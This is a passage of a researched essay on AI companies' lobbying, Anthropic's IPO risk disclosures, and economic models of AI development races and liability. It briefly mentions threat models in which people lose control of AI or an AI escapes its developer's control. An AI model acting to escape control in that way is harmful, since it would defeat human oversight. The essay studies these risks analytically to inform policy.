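# Corporate influence on US AI policy, and whether profit-driven developers can put existential safety first

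## What is the dispute, and who takes part in it?

A handful of American companies build the world's most capable AI systems. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more powerful systems, and pay lobbyists to influence the rules for those systems. Critics conclude that commercial interests distort US policy on AI, and that a company answerable to investors cannot put preventing catastrophe before profit. Defenders reply that legislators would write worse rules without the companies' expertise, and that it is safer for a careful developer to lead the field than a careless one.

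In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. It told investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in September, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague then put the odds of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

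The filing alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. US securities law makes a company liable for leaving out a material risk, so lawyers tend to list everything they can think of. Even by that standard, Anthropic's list is long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in the filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by an AI newsletter writer, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Amodei's estimate is probably better evidence of belief,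 since no law required him to give one, though some critics see such numbers as advertising because they imply that the product is powerful.

Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and Ortutay notes that they present the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The reasoning is that someone will build powerful AI regardless, so it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders, with the revenue to pay for safety research and the standing to influence everyone else. But any competitor can make the same argument. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.

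### Two claims that people often run together

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. Most statutes use the broader category of catastrophic risk, so a company can obey them without addressing the possibility of extinction. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

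The claim about policy is that laws and regulations are worse for the public because of what companies spend and say. The claim about companies is that they choose profit over safety when the two conflict. Either claim could be true without the other.

A developer whose directors would hold back a dangerous model at great cost could still be very good at lobbying, and might use its influence to get stricter rules or rules that suit its own products. Developers that always choose profit might, in turn, have little influence over legislators. Congress might regulate them strictly over their objections, or leave them alone for reasons of its own, such as a fear of falling behind China or a general dislike of regulation. Weak rules therefore do not by themselves prove that companies weakened them.

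The two claims bear on each other. If developers cannot restrain themselves but policy is sound, the law can restrain them in the ordinary way. If developers influence policy but can also restrain themselves, much depends on their goodwill, which may be real. The worrying case is when both claims hold, because any law that would correct the companies' incentives then has to pass through a process they influence.

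### How the United States makes rules for AI

To become national law, a bill needs a majority in both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then the president's signature. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. This process favours a bill's opponents, because they can stop it at any one of these stages.

Companies and their critics try to influence AI policy through lobbyists, super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Lobbyists are paid to persuade legislators and officials, and federal law requires them to disclose what they spend or earn. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do political work and need not publish its donors' names.

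The president can act faster than Congress, but the effects are less lasting. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it cannot put new legal duties on private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. The next president can also revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. Agencies write regulations under the statutes that Congress has passed. The Pentagon also has power over AI companies because it chooses whose AI to buy, and the Commerce Department because it decides which advanced chips can be exported.

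Because the large developers do business nationwide, one big state can in practice set a rule for the whole country. California and New York both passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Preemption is an attractive goal for a company facing strict states and a gridlocked Congress, particularly if the federal law imposes few requirements.

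Courts decide whether a law is constitutional, whether an agency has exceeded its powers, and whether a company must pay for harm it caused. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a company that challenges a regulation is now more likely to win.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has involved several of these bodies without any new act of Congress. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Nolan reports, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Whatever influence AI companies have on government did not protect Anthropic from these actions. A federal district court largely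 sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Critics' most common charge against the whole system is regulatory capture, which means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry or part of it. For example, a rule that burdens the industry as a whole can still benefit its leaders if every large developer can afford to comply and no small one can.

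### The companies, their investors and their critics

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic depend almost wholly on AI for their income. Google and Meta also train their own models, but they earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they could survive a bad year in AI much more easily. Google nevertheless planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026). Elon Musk founded xAI, which belongs to his company SpaceX. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026), though its rocket business accounts for part of that.

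Nvidia designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run their models. Its sales rise when developers build more and fall when the government restricts chip exports, whichever developer is ahead. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many young AI companies and have fought rules they expect to burden start-ups.

These interests overlap, even between competitors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers of computing capacity, so the owner of xAI earns money from one of xAI's main rivals. It is a mistake to treat the industry as a single lobby with a shared goal.

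Advocacy groups on the other side include the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, the Future of Life Institute, and Encode, which campaigns for state safety laws. They have far less money than the companies, and some have ties to the industry. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. Some politicians want to go much further than these groups. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres, as Axios reported.

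### The money at stake

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times its figure for a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Companies that grow this fast prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent short period to a full year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

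Investors expect much more growth. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the first day's closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The $1.5 trillion figure that circulated the day before is not comparable because it is "fully diluted", meaning that it also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for instance to staff with options (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). OpenAI is still private and has put off any listing until 2027. Its latest fundraising reportedly values it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

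Anthropic's spending commitments may affect its conduct more than its revenue does. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered. The October version of the filing put the computing total at $630 billion, and Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount and would owe it whether or not it used the machines.

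A pause would not necessarily bankrupt Anthropic. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). By Tully's account, the company already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. On those figures, it could meet a year's computing bills with no revenue and have some $50 billion left. If it delayed a new model by a few months, it would lose customers, its lead and part of its share price, and its managers would have to weigh those losses rather than the risk of bankruptcy.

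Sums of this size also explain the interest in politics. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. One per cent of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading is $13 billion, a hundred times as much. Trying to influence a law can therefore be worth the money even if the law would change a company's prospects only slightly.

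### What would count as putting safety first

All the large developers say they take safety seriously, and all spend money on it. This is weak evidence that they put existential safety first, because much safety work also improves the product. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or leaks their data, for example. A useful test has to look at cases where safety and profit conflict. A company prioritises existential safety if it reliably accepts a material loss of revenue, speed or market position to lower the risk.

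"Material" has roughly the sense it has in securities law, a loss big enough for a sensible investor to care about. "Reliably" means that accepting one such loss is not enough. The company must be willing to bear the loss when cash is short and a rival has just released something better, and even after its founders have left. Legal structure is relevant to whether that willingness outlasts the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This duty does not require them to put safety first.

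In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic rejected terms the government wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It has warned investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases as a result, so it accepted a risk of real loss on a point of principle. This is evidence against the claim that a company with investors can never take such a risk. But surveillance and autonomous weapons are at most a part of existential risk, and one refusal cannot show that a company will reliably put principle before profit.

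On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other developers do, but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the whole industry does. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many researchers think this process is the most likely way for people to lose control of the technology.

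Anthropic's defenders reply that if one careful company stops and three others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company will have given up its influence for nothing. The test allows for this, since only losses that lower the risk count. But a company can easily abuse this allowance by describing almost any sacrifice as futile while its competitors carry on. The most telling evidence will come from steps that lower the risk whatever rivals do, such as withholding a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or supporting a binding law that would cost the company money.

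## Why might a profit-seeking developer spend too little on preventing catastrophe?

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the person who decides to act. A factory that dumps waste into a river saves the cost of disposal, while the towns downstream pay for clean water. Frontier AI may create the same problem. A developer keeps the revenue from a more capable model, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no shares in the company and never agreed to the risk. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses could therefore spend too little on prevention, even if nobody there is reckless or thinks the danger is smaller than outsiders do.

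An example with invented figures shows how large the gap could be. A developer worth $1 trillion can buy a safeguard for $5 billion, which would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, or one in a thousand. The catastrophe would destroy the company and cost society $1,000 trillion. (That is what 100 million deaths come to at $10 million each, roughly the value US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules.)

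| Illustrative figures | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Value of cutting its chance by 0.1 point | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Smallest cut in risk worth $5 billion | 0.0005 points | 0.5 points |

The safeguard is worth 200 times its price to society but only a fifth of its price to the company, so the company turns it down. The last row gives the break-even cut in risk, which is the safeguard's cost divided by the loss. A $5 billion safeguard that cuts the risk by between 0.0005 and 0.5 percentage points is therefore worth buying for society but not for the company. Other figures would change these thresholds, but the ratio between them always equals the ratio between the two losses, which here is a thousand to one.

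A developer also captures only part of the benefit it creates, which can make it release a product too late. A company that earned only a small fraction of the value of a cancer cure, for example, might be too slow to release it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out when this effect cancels the neglect of harm to outsiders for a company with no rivals. The company's timing is right for society only if the harm to outsiders, divided by the company's own liability, equals the customers' gain divided by the company's profit. In the example, the harm to outsiders is 999 times the company's loss, so customers would have to gain $999 for every dollar of profit. That is a lot, though perhaps not impossible for a technology that cured major diseases. But a safeguard that costs money and little time preserves nearly all of those gains, so they are a poor reason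 to refuse it.

### Why the company's loss has a ceiling

The company can lose at most $1 trillion because that is all it has. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they could cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters them too little. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of liability doesn't affect how they behave.

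In Shavell's model, spending x on care lowers the probability, p(x), of an accident that would cause a loss of ℓ. Society does best when x + p(x)ℓ is as small as possible. An injurer with assets y, smaller than ℓ, must pay for any accident but can lose only y. If indifferent to risk as such, the injurer will therefore minimise x + p(x)y instead, which means taking less care, or none if y is small enough. The injurer may also take up an activity that society would be better off without. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. A frontier developer could make both mistakes, by training a model that nobody should train yet and by spending too little on its safeguards.

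The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing, so even one with few assets may find it worth taking that care. But the court must be able to tell what proper care is. For a nuclear plant, it can draw on decades of engineering standards, whereas the leading AI developers disagree about what would make a much more capable model safe.

Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at what they paid for their shares, since victims generally cannot pursue them if the company cannot pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, notes that several legal doctrines still expose owners to liability, and that limited liability works as a subsidy to enterprise. For most businesses this subsidy is probably worth having. Lenders and customers can demand better terms from a risky company, but a stranger who dies in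 a pandemic never had the chance to negotiate. The subsidy is also larger for a business that could do more harm than it could pay for.

Insurance alone does not solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought full coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne, so they have little reason to buy it. Several proposals for reforming liability try to address this. But after extinction no court would be left to award damages, so the law can only act before the harm occurs.

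### Racing to the precipice

Competition gives a company another reason to spend less on safety, since money and time spent on safety can't be used to get ahead of rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this that later economists have built on.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

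A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety, since a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner when capabilities vary widely.

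Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. If μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 in a race of two and s = 1/5 in a race of five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

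Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

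Throughout the table, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, choosing a safety level s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be careful, but it takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind.

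More teams generally mean more risk, but they can lower it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble with safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Every team in this model loses everything in a disaster, with no cap on its losses, yet teams still cut corners because of enmity (e), which measures how bad they think a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. If e were 0.1, five teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would all choose complete safety. How far AI companies would cut corners therefore depends a good deal on how much worse the people who run them think extinction is than coming second. Altman's 2015 message to Musk about not leaving AI to Google expresses some enmity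 in this sense, but we can't infer how much.

In this very simple model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, there is only one prize, and no government can intervene. Its percentages help show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but they are useless as forecasts.

### What later models confirm and what they reverse

The finding about the number of firms has held up fairly well. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor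 speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a higher chance of ruin does not deter a race when everyone shares the ruin.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggested that developers in a concentrated market might take fuller account of safety risks. But they also warned that concentration could contribute to regulatory capture, so a gain in safety might come with worse rules.

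In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of the contest to be first from that of the externality, which is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger. Gan modeled three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it outperforms the best human experts in every field. The model assumes that racing labs cover this stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs share a common limit on the proportion of computing that goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk on average, and the externality accounts for the rest. If the assumed chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44%.

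Gan's 69 months comes from the common limit that makes the labs best off as a group, with no weight on harm to anyone else. On these assumptions, the race is much too fast even for the companies in it. A limit set to account for the rest of humanity's losses might well be stricter, although it would also have to account for what people lose by waiting for useful AI.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and reaches a more hopeful result. Each firm can change its development speed at any time and respond to the other. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

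Whether firms race depends on how the danger compares with the rewards of being ahead. Let λ be the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace and they race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain a safe pace, and racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome. Between those values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down for a while. That small difference is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would earn more if both slowed down.

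Choi and colleagues also find that firms hold back when the danger is high enough. In their model of two firms deciding when to release a product, a moderate risk leads both to release too early. At a higher risk, each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe, and at a very high risk neither releases early. However, they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after a bad first period and so prevent further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice much better than an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

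These models disagree about whether great danger slows companies down, and I think the disagreement comes from what one company's restraint can achieve.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a leader that pauses makes the world safer for a time. If three rivals are equally capable and any of them could cause the catastrophe, one firm's pause reduces the danger much less. The firms in the models also agree on how large the risk is, but real developers disagree, and the one that keeps going is likely to be the one that thinks the risk is smallest.

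Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 paper. If a firm can hide new models for a while, it can break an understanding about a safe pace and build a lead before its rival notices, so secrecy makes that pace harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch a rival that cheats. AI companies do respond to each other, so the newer result is probably the better guide, and it favours letting outsiders see what developers have built but not released.

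*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to governments.

In that 2026 paper, self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, because a country that loses the race still keeps part of the benefit if the outcome is safe.

There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a simple race game made more unsafe choices when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's behaviour. This fits the 2013 model, in which weak teams take more risks. But the pattern comes from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not include an externality.

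### How much should society spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up around 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

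The baseline case in Jones's model assumes a one-time 1% chance of extinction in ten years. No amount of spending can lower that risk below 0.5%, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP per year. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, mostly where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

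The higher figures do not fit well with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but a 0.33-percentage-point cut in risk is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the March 2025 draft measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. With consistent units, the baseline assumptions would not justify any spending, because under them an entire year of US output would cut risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

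Spending 1% of US GDP a year on AI safety for ten years would cost about $3 trillion, or $8,500 per person, and would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to believe that the spending could remove about a twelfth of it. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would only have to believe that it could remove less than 1% of it. Whether the spending is worthwhile therefore depends on how much risk each dollar of safety research removes, which nobody knows.

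In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend on preventing catastrophe is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special weight on future generations, supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Both arguments are about what a whole society should spend, and no single developer would earn that money back, which is why Jones describes the AI labs' externalities as "huge".

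### Is safety good business anyway?

The most familiar reply from companies and their defenders, that customers pay for reliability, is largely right for ordinary harms. A bank will quickly notice if a model leaks its data or invents figures, and will drop it. But the bank has little reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, and a biology company might even pay more for a version that refuses fewer questions.

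Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout argues that market forces reinforce the law where a product harms its own buyers or the risks are small, but discipline companies too little where a catastrophe would harm outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in finding a need for insurance, but the distinction rests on standard economics.

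Fear of ruining its brand also gives a developer some reason to prevent harm to people who never bought its product, since such harm can cause a scandal. But the brand is part of the company's value, so the $1 trillion in the example already includes its loss. Counting the brand therefore doesn't raise the ceiling on what the company can lose. Trout adds that an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company would then bear only part of the damage from its own accident, and even a careful company could suffer for a competitor's carelessness.

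Reputation is also a weak incentive to prevent rare events, because managers get so little feedback. A company that ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe each year would have a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one, and its managers would look prudent for having saved money on precautions. Commercial pressure helps indirectly, since some precautions against everyday failures, such as better monitoring of AI agents, also guard against worse ones. But it gives companies little reason to take precautions that only matter in a catastrophe.

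Employees can care about harm to strangers even when it doesn't affect company profits, and AI researchers are scarce enough for their employers to listen. Their concern can extend to existential risk. Fudenberg and Koh cite an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Their appeal to the government suggests they doubted their employers could slow down alone. But staff who own shares also stand to gain financially from faster development, and when the most worried people resign, those who remain are on average less worried.

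The reply that founders would die too is stronger than critics usually allow. If the catastrophe in the example would kill everyone, the safeguard would cost someone with $20,000 of shares in the company about $100. It would also raise that person's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage point, which is worth $10,000 at the government's value of a life. The founders and nearly every other shareholder should want the company to buy it, because the ceiling on the company's financial losses doesn't cover the loss of their own lives.

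Even so, owners' interest in staying alive may not change what the company does. Managers are judged by the share price, which does not include the value of shareholders' lives, and no small shareholder can change the decision alone. A founder with enough votes could, but one who expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway gains little safety by holding back, and one who thinks the rival is more careless may feel safer racing. Jones described this reasoning to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Fear of death therefore gives founders a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but a much weaker reason to slow down alone.

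Anthropic tells investors that it must keep up with its competitors, relying on the argument that a careful leader is better than a careless one. The models give this argument some support. In the 2013 model with public information, the leading firm takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down as well. A promise to slow down only if others do can also help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a conditional strategy can keep both firms at a safe pace, provided each can see what the other is doing.

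However, caution lowers a team's score in the 2013 model, so the less careful of two equally capable teams wins. A careful newcomer also adds a competitor, which can itself raise the risk. With μ and e equal to 1 and no information, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%, and the newcomer must be safe enough, and win often enough, to offset that increase. Gan finds that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than it would under a rule for everyone. The case for a careful leader is therefore strongest for a company that is well ahead and willing to give up some of its lead, and weakest for one that is in a close race and keeps postponing any slowdown until it is further ahead.

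## How do AI companies try to shape US policy, and does the money work?

If no developer can slow the race alone, the remedy is a rule that binds them all, which only government can make. But officials depend on the developers for much of what they know about the technology, and the developers and their investors pay for lobbyists, research and election advertising. This spending is fairly easy to add up, but its effect is much harder to determine, because a legislator who sides with a company may have agreed with it anyway.

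### How companies reach officials

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European organisations. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels of industry influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

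| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to status and expertise | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing procedure | 1 |

Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so their counts reflect what informed outsiders notice and probably understate what companies do in private. Most interviewees were worried about the industry's influence but did not think it had captured US policy yet.

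Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would cost America its race with China, and promoting their own voluntary safety policies as the natural starting point for any law. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, mapped industry influence from news stories. The most common arguments it found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Officials hear these arguments much more often than the replies, though the arguments aren't wrong just because they suit the companies.

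Direct lobbying mostly consists of meetings, briefings and dinners. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel obliged to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade groups lobby for many companies at once, and a current congressional staffer said these groups generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support a rule in public while its trade group fights it. Another interviewee thought apparent consensus across the industry was by far the strongest influence on governments.

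Companies also control much of the information that officials would need to regulate them. Interviewees complained that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers say little about their training data. Disclosure matters even more for existential safety, because in the economic models where rivals can sustain a safe pace, each must be able to see what the others are doing.

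Universities rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models, so many academics depend on the companies for it. Companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind. The former staffer described them supporting people who already agreed with them. These people can be entirely sincere, but the funding changes whose research gets done and who can afford to attend hearings.

Staff also move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues cite a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The study's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter. Research on lobbying in general provides better evidence. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had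 worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients were evidently paying for the connection as well as the expertise.

Industry money can reach congressional offices more directly, by funding staff with technical backgrounds whom Congress has no budget to hire. These staff can prevent badly drafted laws, but the former staffer thought they also made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Outside groups can also pay for aides' educational trips. Ethics rules generally limit a company that employs lobbyists to a one-day event, but some nonprofits can host aides for longer, even if their donors include technology companies.

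### What companies tell the agencies

An agency that proposes a regulation must normally invite written comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Some worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies.

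Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, supplementary files and anything under two pages, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the sources that the comments cited. On 101 documents they had annotated by hand, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect extraction.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which may be because firms leave the legal arguments to their associations.

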